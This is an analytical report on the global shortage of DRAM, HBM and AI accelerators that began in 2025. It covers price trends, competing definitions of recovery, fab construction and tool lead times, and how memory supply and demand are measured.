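# Forecasting when memory and GPU supply will recover from the shortage of the mid-2020s

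## What is scarce and what would count as recovery

A worldwide shortage of memory chips took hold in the second half of 2025. The processors that run artificial intelligence had already been hard to buy since 2023. Both shortages exist mainly because a handful of very large companies are building AI data centres faster than chipmakers can add production. By the end of 2026 ordinary memory chips cost roughly four times as much as a year earlier, and makers of phones and PCs could not get all the memory they wanted. Forecasts for the end of the memory shortage run from mid-2027 to 2030 and beyond, partly because forecasters estimate supply and demand differently and partly because they use the word "recovery" for different events.

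### The chips and their makers

Computers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM is working memory, which holds whatever the processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash, used in solid-state drives, phones and memory cards, is slower but keeps its contents without power. Most of the abbreviations in price reports refer to types of DRAM. DDR4 and its successor DDR5 go into PCs and servers, LPDDR into phones, and GDDR into graphics cards. An RDIMM is a server module made of DDR chips.

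High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM whose chips are stacked and mounted right beside an AI processor, so that data moves very quickly between the memory and the processor. All other DRAM is called conventional. Both kinds are made from the same silicon wafers, but HBM uses more silicon per bit, so each wafer that a company moves to HBM removes more bits from the conventional supply than it adds to the HBM supply. This trade-off makes the present upturn in DRAM unlike any earlier one, as TechInsights argued in *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026).

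An accelerator is a processor built for AI work, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPU. Accelerators can't work without HBM, so a lack of HBM directly limits how many AI systems anyone can buy, as the market researcher IDC points out in *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026). Nvidia and Google design their accelerators but rely on other companies, mainly Taiwan's TSMC, to make them. TSMC also joins each chip to its HBM in a packaging process called CoWoS.

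Three companies take almost nine-tenths of the world's DRAM revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, South Korea's Samsung had 37.8% and SK hynix 28.7%, and the American firm Micron had 20.6%, according to the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, cited in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). China's CXMT comes fourth. The research firm Counterpoint put its share at 9%, up from 5% a year before, as 박 (2026) reported in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. The smaller Taiwanese makers Nanya, Winbond and PSMC sell older types that the big three are giving up, and each increased its DRAM revenue by about half or more in the third quarter. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron also make NAND flash, as do Kioxia, SanDisk and the Chinese firm YMTC.

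### Contract prices and spot prices

Memory has two prices. One is the contract price, which a memory maker negotiates with a large buyer, such as a PC brand or cloud company, usually every quarter and sometimes every month. Contract prices therefore move in steps. Jeong's *DRAM, November Contract Price 'Stable'* (2021) reports that the big changes come in the first month of a quarter, when the two sides sign. That year, the price of a standard PC chip dropped 9.5% in October and did not change in November.

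The spot price is what traders and module makers pay for small day-to-day purchases. It reacts to news sooner than the contract price, but only a small part of the world's memory is sold at it. The two prices can move in opposite directions for months. *반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점* (2026), a report in the Korean business daily Edaily, describes spot prices falling in November 2026 while contract prices kept rising. The falling spot price alarmed investors in chip shares, but the report's main forecast was that Samsung and SK hynix would sell DRAM at an average price 40% higher in 2027 than in 2026.

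### From falling prices to shortage

While AI companies were waiting for accelerators in 2023 and 2024, conventional DRAM and NAND flash were plentiful. In November 2024 the contract price of a standard PC memory chip, an 8-gigabit DDR4, fell 20.6% to $1.35, and the price of a standard NAND chip fell 29.8%, according to Asia Economy's *November DRAM and NAND Prices Fall Most Sharply This Year*. Prices reached their low point in early 2025. The DDR4 price then rose every month from April to October, when it reached $7.00 for the first time since December 2018, according to Financial News' *Soaring Prices for Legacy DRAM* (2025).

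Older types of memory chip became scarce first, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were moving production towards AI memory and too few general-purpose chips remained. The price of one DDR4 chip rose from $2.40 on 21 May 2025 to $8.95 in early November, Financial News reported.

The newer chips followed that autumn, when cloud providers raised their orders for servers. TrendForce had expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. At the end of October, it raised that forecast to 18–23% in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). Four weeks later, TrendForce (2025) forecast a rise of 45–50%, which matched the actual increase for the quarter, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

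The October release also explains how a shortage spreads from one type of DRAM to another. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e, then the current generation of HBM, sold for more than four times the price of DDR5, so makers had a strong reason to favour it. TrendForce expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM3e in the first quarter of 2026, which would give makers a reason to shift capacity back.

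Demand also changed, and the shortage became mainly one of ordinary server memory rather than the HBM people associate with AI. AI companies were spending a smaller share of their computing on training models and a larger share on running them, and cloud providers bought more general-purpose servers for this work, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). Those servers use ordinary RDIMMs. ifeng's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports Counterpoint figures showing that cloud AI systems now have two GPUs per CPU, down from four. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled, while revenue from DDR chips rose 500%.

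### Contract prices in 2026

Most reports repeat TrendForce's quarterly projections of memory price increases. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce initially projected 55–60%, then raised this to 90–95% on 2 February, citing a widening gap between supply and demand (TrendForce, 2026). Its *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) projected another 58–63% for the second quarter. The projected increases then fell to 13–18% for the third quarter, in *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and 10–15% for the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported the fourth-quarter figure in October, and TrendForce repeated it on 1 December.

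Each of these rises applies to a price that the previous one has already lifted, so they multiply. Taking the middle of each range:

1.925 × 1.605 × 1.155 × 1.125 ≈ 4.0

| Quarter | Projected rise in conventional DRAM contract price | Price level (4Q 2025 = 100) | Change in revenue of the whole DRAM industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Q 2026 | 90–95% | 193 | +81% |
| 2Q 2026 | 58–63% | 309 | +59.5% |
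| 3Q 2026 | 13–18% | 357 | +24.5% |
| 4Q 2026 | 10–15% | 401 | no figure yet |

The ranges imply a price 3.7 to 4.3 times its level at the end of 2025. Measured from the third quarter of 2025, before the 45–50% jump, the multiple is nearly six.

These are projections, and TrendForce has published a clear after-the-fact figure for only the first quarter, when it put the price rise at about 93–98%, a little above its own last forecast. Revenue gives a rough check on the other quarters, since it is price times the number of bits sold. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* reports that second-quarter DRAM revenue rose 59.5% to $154.7 billion while shipments grew only modestly, which fits a price rise of about 60%. In the third quarter revenue grew 24.5% to $192.6 billion, which is 5 to 10% more than the projected price rise can account for. Higher bit shipments, more expensive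 HBM4 or a price rise above the projected range could each explain the difference. For the fourth quarter, Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026) gives an early indication that contract prices rose by more than 10%. Over the first three quarters together, revenue multiplied by 3.6, almost exactly as the projected prices did.

Some published price increases probably apply only to particular customers or products. In Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), TrendForce relays reports that DRAM contract prices would rise about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth, which would bring the price multiple for the year close to six. But a 40% price rise in a quarter when revenue grew 24.5% would mean that shipments shrank by about a tenth, and TrendForce had expected them to grow.

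The December Eastmoney report also gives an increase smaller than fourfold. It lists a standard DDR5 chip at about $52 in October, a record for the tenth month in a row but only somewhat more than double its price at the end of 2025. The chip's price had already jumped before the new year, so it rose less afterward. Server memory may also have risen faster than the average. Fourfold is a fair estimate for conventional DRAM as a whole, but an individual buyer's increase could be quite different.

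NAND flash followed a similar course. TrendForce projected successive contract price increases of 55–60%, 70–75%, 10–15% and 15–20%. Compounding the midpoints gives a price about 3.6 times the starting level.

How long the shortage lasts matters to people who buy devices and to anyone who wants to know how fast AI can grow. In July, TrendForce expected laptop prices to rise across the board and phone brands to raise theirs. It had noted in the spring that the memory in some cheap electronics cost more than the product sold for. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), TrendForce estimated that the major cloud providers' capital spending would grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory would take 47% of it in the first year and 68% in the second. If those estimates are right and 2025 spending is set at 100, total spending will rise from 198 in 2026 to 297 in 2027, and memory spending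 will rise from 93 to 202. Spending on everything else, including buildings, power and processors, will fall by about a tenth, from 105 to 95.

### Four events that people call recovery

Four different things can happen to a memory market that forecasters and journalists then describe as the end of the shortage.

- Prices stop rising. This is the first quarter in which the contract price of conventional DRAM is no higher than in the quarter before.
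- Prices fall. This is the first quarter in which that price is lower than in the quarter before.
- Supply meets demand without rationing. A buyer who accepts the going contract price gets the full quantity ordered. The shortfall, which is demand minus supply as a percentage of demand, is zero.
- Prices return to their earlier level. The natural reference point is the end of 2025, where the multiple of four starts, though prices had by then already risen by almost half in one quarter. A return to the price of mid-2025 is a much harder test.

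The end of 2026 gives good reasons not to treat the first as a sign that the third is close. TrendForce attributed the slower price rises of the fourth quarter to price ceilings in long-term agreements, which covered nearly half of the volume that buyers purchased, and to PC and phone makers being close to the most they could pay. Neither increases supply. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in October that price growth was slowing sharply while manufacturers held back shipments. Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. That can hardly be true of the whole market, since TrendForce expected total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, but it may well be true for the smaller buyers whom the makers serve last.

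Prices can also fall while a chip is still hard to get. In November 2026 the price of the commodity NAND used in memory cards and USB sticks fell for the first time in 23 months. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) attributes the fall to customers switching to other types of NAND because the chip had become so expensive and scarce. Reduced demand can also close the shortfall without any increase in supply. In the spring of 2026, for example, TrendForce saw PC and phone makers putting less storage into each device, which brings demand closer to supply.

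The four events can happen far apart, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the contract price, indexed to 100 at the end of 2025, is 400 in the fourth quarter of 2026, and makers fill 90% of the orders they receive. Prices rise 5% in each of the next two quarters, then stay at 441 because of price ceilings and buyers' resistance to further increases. Supply grows 6% a quarter and demand 4%, so makers fill a slightly larger share of orders each quarter and reach 100% in the sixth. Prices begin to fall a quarter later, by 10% a quarter.

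| Event | When it happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Prices stop rising | 3Q 2027 |
| Supply meets demand without rationing | 2Q 2028 |
| Prices fall | 3Q 2028 |
| Prices return to their level at the end of 2025 | 1Q 2032 |

The first and last rows are four and a half years apart. If the price fell 20% a quarter, it would return to its old level in the first quarter of 2030, still two and a half years after it stopped rising. Two forecasters who expect this same price path could therefore disagree, with one forecasting a recovery in 2027 and the other ruling one out before 2030.

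Annual averages can also hide when prices stop rising. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce expected DRAM prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. At the bottom of those ranges, prices would stop rising in the third quarter. At the midpoints, the average price for 2027 would be about 45% above the 2026 average, because prices ended 2026 so far above where they began. The Korean forecast of a 40% rise is therefore compatible with prices that barely move after the summer.

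The fourth event may never happen. IDC leaves open whether makers of cheap phones and PCs will have to design around permanently higher memory prices.

This scheme fits accelerators less well because they have no quarterly contract survey like TrendForce's for DRAM, and much of what buyers pay depends on private agreements. Only the third test still applies, which is whether a customer who orders at the going price gets the full order in roughly the time it takes to make the chips.

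## From an investment decision to finished memory chips

Unless demand falls, rationing will end only when memory makers produce more bits, and most of the extra bits must eventually come from new factories. A chip factory, or fab, is slow to build. Its tools need a cleanroom, a hall with almost dust-free air, so a company with no free cleanroom space can't add tools however much money it has. Manish Bhatia, Micron's chief operating officer, told analysts after the company's September 2026 results that cleanroom space was the main constraint for the whole industry. AI demand had taken off too recently for companies to have finished the cleanrooms they started in response.

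A new memory fab takes roughly two to five years to go from investment decision to volume output. Most of that variation comes from permitting and construction times, which differ widely by country. Memory makers can add output faster in several other ways, but each adds only a limited amount.

### The decision, the site and the permits

A company that already owns suitable land can decide within weeks. On 29 June 2026, SK hynix announced that it would spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) at three South Korean sites over the coming decades (Wang 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). On 7 August its board approved two of the fabs (권 2026, *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*). Y2 is the second fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, and M17 is at Cheongju, in the centre of the country. Spending on the two will run through 2031 (Evertiq 2026, *SK hynix invests $38 billion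 in chip plants in South Korea*). Companies can hesitate for much longer before a board vote, because earlier building booms ended in gluts.

A company without a site has to find one that meets demanding conditions. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that a modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day and that the most advanced fabs each use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. The ground must not shake, and the company needs skilled workers and an international airport nearby. Chipmakers often buy more land than they need at first. This helps explain why so much of the new memory capacity is going up beside existing fabs or on sites the companies chose years ago.

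Permits take longest in the United States. Larger fab projects can need 12 to 18 months to get them, according to a White House advisory council cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. The council named Clean Air Act permits as the biggest obstacle. Federal subsidies can add a further review, because the agency that pays them must consider the project's environmental effects. Full environmental impact statements, the most thorough kind of review, took 4.5 years on average between 2013 and 2018.

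Micron's planned fab in New York State is the clearest example of such delays among memory fabs. Tom's Hardware listed it among the subsidised projects that environmental reviews and local opposition had held up. By September 2025 Micron had finished only the first phases of its environmental study there. It broke ground in January 2026 and expects the fab to supply chips from 2030. South Korea's government is trying to shorten the same stage by speeding up development of a national industrial complex at Yongin. Samsung now aims to open its first fab there in 2029, one to two years earlier than planned, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026).

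### The shell and the cleanroom

Builders first put up the shell, the structure without its production tools, which accounts for 20 to 40% of the cost of a new fab. Using an industry database, VerWey found that 635 new fabs between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or a little under two years, from the start of construction to the start of production. This excludes time spent on permits and preparation.

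| Region | Average days from construction start to production, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| The Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s, while Taiwan's hardly changed. Semiconductor Digest reported estimates from an industry talk that include permits and design. By those estimates, a fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, compared with about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan.

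These averages are probably too short for the memory fabs now under construction, which are far bigger than most fabs of the 1990s. VerWey found that the largest fabs in South Korea, those able to process at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 664 days on average, but there were only seven. SK hynix's first Yongin fab, Y1, has been under construction since February 2025 and is taking much longer. The building has three stacked production levels, and SK hynix has been rushing to finish its first cleanroom by February 2027 (Han, 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*). By November 2026 builders had completed the frame of the first section, and the first production wafers were due in the fourth quarter of 2027 (이, 2026, *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*). On that schedule, the first cleanroom takes 24 months and the first wafers take 32 to 34, which is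 about a year longer than the Korean average despite the rush.

The work inside the shell follows a fixed order, which outsiders can track through the contracts that suppliers disclose. At Samsung's fifth Pyeongtaek fab (P5), one supplier won a contract for cleanroom equipment in July 2026, another for piping in September and a third for electrical work in October. In December a fourth disclosed a contract that analysts took to be for the system that feeds chemicals to the production tools (박, 2026, *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동*). Chipmakers usually order this system shortly before the main tools, so the December contract suggests that P5 is nearing tool installation.

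More money speeds up only some of this process. In December 2025, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) noted that cleanrooms were taking longer to build in different countries. Six months later, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, attributed the delays to long construction lead times, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, complex regulations and the need for better energy infrastructure. The big makers are all building at once, so they're competing for the same specialist contractors. Samsung's construction affiliate has reportedly passed office building projects to other firms to concentrate on fabs.

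### Ordering and installing the tools

According to Semiconductor Digest, a large fab holds about 2,000 process tools, each with an average of 50 connections for gases, chemicals, water, power and exhaust. That comes to about 100,000 connections. The chipmaker orders the tools for a new fab during construction, so the wait for them overlaps with the building work.

Two big Korean projects suggest how long chipmakers wait for tools. Wang (2026) reports in *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* that SK hynix began ordering tools for Yongin in July 2026, but 박 dates the first orders for the main tools to October. The first tools should arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three to eight months after the first orders. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* that Samsung was in the last stage of choosing toolmakers for P5's first line in July 2026, while the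 building's frame was still going up. The tools were then due in July or August 2027, but Samsung has been discussing May or June with its suppliers, which would be 10 or 11 months after it chose them.

Both customers also had to wait for their buildings, so neither gap is a toolmaker's minimum delivery time. The date of a formal order is also a poor guide to delivery time. Industry observers expect Samsung to place most of its main orders for P5 in April or May 2027, only about a month before the tools arrive. Toolmakers can't build such machines in a month, so they must be starting work based on earlier commitments.

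Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, which print the finest patterns on the wafer, are the tools most likely to cause a delay. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. VerWey quotes a description of ASML shipping one scanner in 40 freight containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Micron's technology chief, Scott DeBoer, told analysts in September 2026 that EUV was critical to all advanced generations of DRAM from then on. Processor makers such as TSMC buy the same scanners, so memory companies can't count on getting ASML's whole output.

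Micron has signed a multi-year EUV supply agreement with ASML, according to a summary of its June 2026 earnings call by Dolphin Research. Companies rarely make multi-year commitments for equipment they could buy at any time, so Micron presumably sees a risk of a scanner shortage. But Bhatia named cleanroom space as the tighter limit. Scanners are more likely to become the limit in 2028, when several large cleanrooms will need tools at about the same time.

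Once the tools arrive, engineers connect them, tune them and run test wafers. At Yongin this stage should take eight to ten months, from the cleanroom's opening in February 2027 to the first production wafers in the fourth quarter.

### From the first wafer to volume output

A DRAM wafer goes through hundreds of steps and, as a rule of thumb, spends about three months on the line. HBM takes longer because the chips must then be stacked and tested, which requires separate buildings. Samsung has brought forward the opening of an HBM plant at Onyang by about a year, to June 2028, according to *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026). Micron expects its HBM packaging plant in Singapore to add meaningfully to its supply during 2027.

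Customers then test the chips before they buy in volume, a step known as qualification. Each customer does this separately for each product. By December 2025, for example, Micron had completed qualification of its newest DDR5 chip with several device makers, while its largest solid-state drives were just entering qualification at several cloud companies. Qualification is easier when a new fab makes an already approved design, since the customer only has to check that the chips from the new line are as good as the old ones.

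Output also grows slowly after the line has started. Mehrotra said that production from new fabs becomes meaningful only "a few quarters after initial output" (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). Those quarters have to cover qualification, delivery of more tools and the rise in yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The first batch of tools at Yongin will handle only about 20,000 wafers a month, a fifth of the 100,000 that VerWey uses as the benchmark for a large fab.

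It is easy to underestimate how much gradual tool installation and low early yields limit supply. Suppose a fab has room for 100,000 wafers a month, and its owner installs enough tools each quarter to process another 20,000 a month. Yield starts at 50% of its normal level and rises to 70%, 85%, 95% and 100% over the next four quarters.

| Quarter after first wafers | Wafers a month | Yield, % of normal | Output, equivalent wafers a month |
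|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 70 | 28,000 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 85 | 51,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 95 | 76,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

In its first year, this fab produces 41% of its full-capacity output. A forecaster who assumed full output from the date of the first wafers would overstate that year's supply by a factor of about 2.4. The numbers are invented, but Micron describes the same pattern.

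### Faster ways to add output

The quickest way to make more bits is node migration, which means moving an existing line to a denser manufacturing process so that each wafer holds more memory. It needs no new building. Micron planned to ship about 20% more DRAM bits in 2026 and expected its newest process, 1-gamma, to be the main source of that growth. By September, 1-gamma already accounted for most of the bits Micron was making. So a maker with almost no spare floor space can still increase its supply of bits by around a fifth in a year.

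It can't do so every year. If the new process gives 30% more bits per wafer and the company converts half its wafers in each of two years, output rises by 15% in the first year and 13% in the second, then stops growing until the next process is ready. Each new process also brings a smaller gain than the one before, which Micron's executives repeatedly gave as a reason for slow supply growth. Bhatia expected growth in the industry's DRAM supply to slow in 2027. Micron plans to ramp its next process, 1-delta, in the second half of that year.

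Another route is to put tools into an existing empty cleanroom. On Yongin's timetable, this takes eight to ten months to produce the first wafers, plus the wait for the tools. In 2026, however, hardly any empty cleanrooms remained. The three big makers now describe the same plan for avoiding another such shortage. Kim Woo-hyun, SK hynix's chief financial officer, said in October that the company would put up the frames of its new fabs sooner but open the cleanrooms in stages, according to 정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*. Samsung intends to secure cleanrooms first and move tools in as demand requires. Bhatia said Micron would equip its cleanrooms in line with demand at the time.

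This policy makes the published building plans a poor guide to future supply. A finished shell produces no chips, and if prices weaken in 2028, the makers can leave part of the new space empty. Adding up every announced fab at full capacity therefore gives an upper limit on supply. But if demand stays strong, the makers will be able to respond much faster than in 2026.

Some makers have converted space from NAND flash to DRAM. This adds DRAM without a new building, but it takes space from NAND, which is also scarce. Micron gave these conversions as one reason industry NAND shipments would grow only about 20% in 2026. A conversion is unlikely to be quicker than filling an empty cleanroom, since the company has to clear out the old tools first, though it may be able to reuse some of them. Micron has given up some NAND space in Singapore for research and trial production of HBM, and its NAND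 supply grew more slowly than the industry's in 2026 as a result.

Converting NAND production to newer generations of flash can also relieve the storage shortage, though it adds no DRAM. 张 mentions market reports that Samsung plans to refit a factory in Xi'an, China, to make a newer generation of flash for AI data centres.

The last route is to buy someone else's fab. In March 2026 Micron completed its purchase from PSMC of a fab at Tongluo, in Taiwan, with about 300,000 square feet of cleanroom. Micron expects meaningful shipments from the fab in its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in September 2027, at least 18 months after the purchase. It also planned to start work on a second cleanroom of similar size at Tongluo by the end of August 2026. A purchase like this adds to the supply of DRAM but not to the world's total cleanroom space, and other fabs have to make whatever PSMC would have made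 there.

### The projects that decide supply until 2029

A small number of buildings will determine how much DRAM the three big makers can add before 2030. China's CXMT is also expanding fast but is not in the table. The estimates, marked "est.", assume eight to ten months from the arrival of tools to the first wafers and two to four quarters from the first wafers to volume output. For fabs with no published schedule, they are based on the average construction times above or the pace of Yongin Y1.

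| Project | Earlier target | First wafers | Volume output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung P4, Pyeongtaek | None for the whole building | Already producing | Rising as Samsung equips more areas | No single date |
| Samsung P5, first building | Operation in 2028 (set November 2025) | Early 2028 (est.) | Late 2028 or early 2029 (est.) | Tools may arrive two months earlier |
| Samsung Yongin, first fab | 2030 or 2031 | 2029 | Late 2029 or 2030 (est.) | One to two years earlier |
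| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | Building complete November 2025 (set April 2024) | 2026 (est.) | 2027 (est.) | Cleanroom opened slightly early |
| SK hynix Yongin Y1 | Building complete May 2027 (set July 2024) | 4Q 2027 | Mid to late 2028 (est.) | First cleanroom three months earlier |
| SK hynix Yongin Y2 and Cheongju M17 | Approved August 2026 | 2028 or 2029 (est.) | Late 2028 to 2030 (est.) | Construction brought forward |
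| Micron Idaho, first fab | Second half of 2027 (set September 2025) | Mid-2027 | First half of 2028 (est.) | A few months earlier |
| Micron Idaho, second fab | After 2028 (set September 2025) | Around the end of 2028 | Second half of 2029 (est.) | Earlier |
| Micron Tongluo, existing fab | Bought March 2026 | 2027 (est.) | From September 2027 | Purchase closed ahead of schedule |
| Micron Tongluo, second cleanroom | Construction to start by August 2026 | 2028 (est.) | Around the start of 2029 (est.) | None known |
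| Micron New York, first fab | Supply from 2030 (set December 2025) | Around 2030 (est.) | 2030 or later | Permits delayed the start |

Micron is also adding cleanroom space at Hiroshima, in Japan. The space is mainly for later generations of DRAM, so it will support node migration more than it will add wafers. Micron's new fab in Singapore will make NAND flash, with first wafers due in the second half of 2028.

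Memory makers have brought forward almost every fab date they have changed, but the nearest dates have moved least. Micron gained a few months in Idaho, SK hynix three months at Yongin, and Samsung perhaps two at P5. The dates for projects that had hardly begun moved much more. Samsung brought its Yongin fab forward by one to two years, and SK hynix moved the completion of its four-fab Yongin complex from 2045 to 2033. These larger changes will have little effect on memory supply in 2027 or 2028. SK hynix warned that even the faster schedule would fall short of the AI memory demand it expects.

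Very little output from new buildings will reach customers before 2028. In 2027 the makers will depend mainly on node migration, M15X and P4, and the first shipments from Tongluo. Idaho and Yongin should begin to matter during 2028, which fits Mehrotra's expectation that supply would improve gradually that year. P5 follows in late 2028 or early 2029. Most of the money Micron added to its fiscal 2027 construction budget will pay for cleanrooms that open in late 2028 or later, so that spending can't produce many chips before 2029.

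Construction dates are harder for companies to slant than supply forecasts, which critics often say exaggerate future shortages to support the companies' prices and shares. Contractors and toolmakers disclose their own contracts, reporters visit the sites, and a maker could hardly hide opening a large cleanroom a year ahead of schedule. Published dates are more likely to be too early than too late, because they usually assume that nothing goes wrong.

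### A fab approved in January 2026

The lag for a company that responded to the shortage at the start of 2026 is the sum of these steps. In the short case, the company builds in South Korea on land for which it already has permits, and takes the Korean average of 20 months from the start of construction to the first wafers. In the long case, it builds in the United States, needs 18 months for permits, and then takes 30 months, the American average for the 2010s. The ramp lasts two quarters in the short case and four in the long one.

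A second company already has an empty cleanroom when it decides to invest. Judging by the Korean projects, it waits three to eleven months for tools. It then needs another eight to ten months to install them and produce the first wafers.

| Step, in months | New fab, short | New fab, long | Empty cleanroom, short | Empty cleanroom, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
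| Construction start to first wafers, including tools | 20 | 30 | – | – |
| Wait for tools | – | – | 3 | 11 |
| Installation to first wafers | – | – | 8 | 10 |
| First wafers to volume output | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 26 | 60 | 17 | 33 |
| Date of volume output | March 2028 | January 2031 | June 2027 | October 2028 |

Starting with an empty cleanroom saves 9 months in the short case and 27 in the long one. The saving is less than the full construction time because a company that has to build can wait for its tools during construction. The short case for the empty cleanroom is close to the roughly 18 months Micron needs at Tongluo.

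The short case for a new fab is too optimistic. Yongin Y1's timetable allows about 33 months from the start of construction to first wafers. On that schedule, a fab begun in January 2026 would produce its first wafers in October 2028 and reach volume output between April and October 2029, which is probably a better estimate for a very large Korean fab. Even five years can be too short, since Micron's New York project spent years on its environmental review before it broke ground.

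The totals could be off by a quarter even if every step went to plan, because "production" can refer to different stages. VerWey measured the time to the start of production, while Micron gives dates for the first finished wafers, which come about three months later.

By late 2028, memory makers should have several fab shells they can equip when orders justify it. If demand then rises again, extra chips could arrive one to two years sooner than they did for companies that had to start construction in 2026.

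## How memory supply and demand are measured

Forecasters measure memory supply and demand in bits, because new fabs will end the shortage only if they add bits faster than demand grows. In November 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs put the DRAM shortfall at about 5% for 2027 and 1% for 2028. Because these gaps are small, a change of a few percentage points in the growth rate of either supply or demand can move the end of the shortage by a year or more.

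### Wafers, bits and yield

The supply side rests on one identity:

bits supplied = wafers × bits per wafer × yield

Bits per wafer is the number of chips that fit on a wafer times the capacity of each chip. For example, a fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month, with 1,000 chips of 16 gigabits on each wafer and a yield of 90%, makes 90 million working chips a month, or 180 million gigabytes. These are round numbers for illustration.

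Growth in wafers, bits per wafer and yield compounds. If the industry processes 8% more wafers, node migration puts 14% more bits on each, and yield stays the same, bit supply grows by 23% (1.08 × 1.14 ≈ 1.23). Capacity, which the industry counts in wafers, grows by only 8%. News reports often confuse capacity growth with bit growth.

Even memory makers are unsure how much the industry will ship. In December 2025, Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more DRAM bits in 2026. By the end of September 2026, it had raised that forecast to the mid-20% range. The revision of about five percentage points is as large as the shortfall Goldman expects in 2027.

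Shipments can also differ from production if makers run down their stocks, but they have little left. Micron held about 120 days of inventory at the end of May 2026, and less than that in DRAM. Much of this inventory was unfinished, given how long a wafer spends in production.

### What HBM costs in ordinary memory

A wafer yields fewer bits of HBM than of DDR5. Micron put the "trade ratio" between them at 3 to 1 in December 2025, meaning that the wafers used to make one bit of HBM could have made three bits of DDR5. Bhatia put the ratio at more than three in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), and Micron expects it to rise with every generation. Micron benefits when buyers believe supply is tight, but an independent cost estimate from TechInsights points to a similar ratio.

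HBM chips are larger than ordinary memory chips because they carry thousands of vertical connections and a much wider interface. Some chips are then lost in stacking. If each chip in a stack has a 99% chance of being bonded successfully, 89% of 12-chip stacks and 85% of 16-chip stacks will work.

Suppose the industry's wafers would produce 100 units of bits if they all made ordinary DRAM. Each percentage point of wafers that moves to HBM removes one unit of ordinary DRAM and adds a third of a unit of HBM.

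| Share of wafers making HBM | Total bits at 3 to 1 | Total bits at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| 20% | 86.7 | 85.0 |
| 30% | 80.0 | 77.5 |

In the 10% row, HBM takes a tenth of the wafers but accounts for only 3.6% of the bits. A forecast that measures demand in plain bits can therefore miss most of the capacity HBM needs. Suppose buyers want 100 units of ordinary DRAM and 5 of HBM this year, and 110 and 10 next year. Plain bits grow by 14%, from 105 to 120. If each HBM bit counts as three, to reflect the wafer capacity it uses, demand grows by 22%, from 115 to 140. Comparing supply and demand in plain bits still works if the forecaster lowers supply growth to reflect the wafers moving to HBM, but both estimates must assume the same amount of HBM.

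Shipments are a better guide than revenue to the amount of HBM sold, because revenue also depends on price. Goldman expects the HBM market to grow from $60 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2027, but 张 reports that it raised its forecast mainly because it assumed higher prices. Samsung plans to more than double its shipments of HBM4 and HBM4E, the two newest generations, in 2027.

### When ordinary DRAM pays better

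An HBM wafer holds about a third as many bits as an ordinary DRAM wafer, so HBM must sell for about three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer. HBM also costs roughly three times as much per bit to make, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, so the two kinds of wafer cost about the same. A maker therefore has no financial reason to prefer one over the other when HBM's price per bit is roughly three times that of ordinary DRAM.

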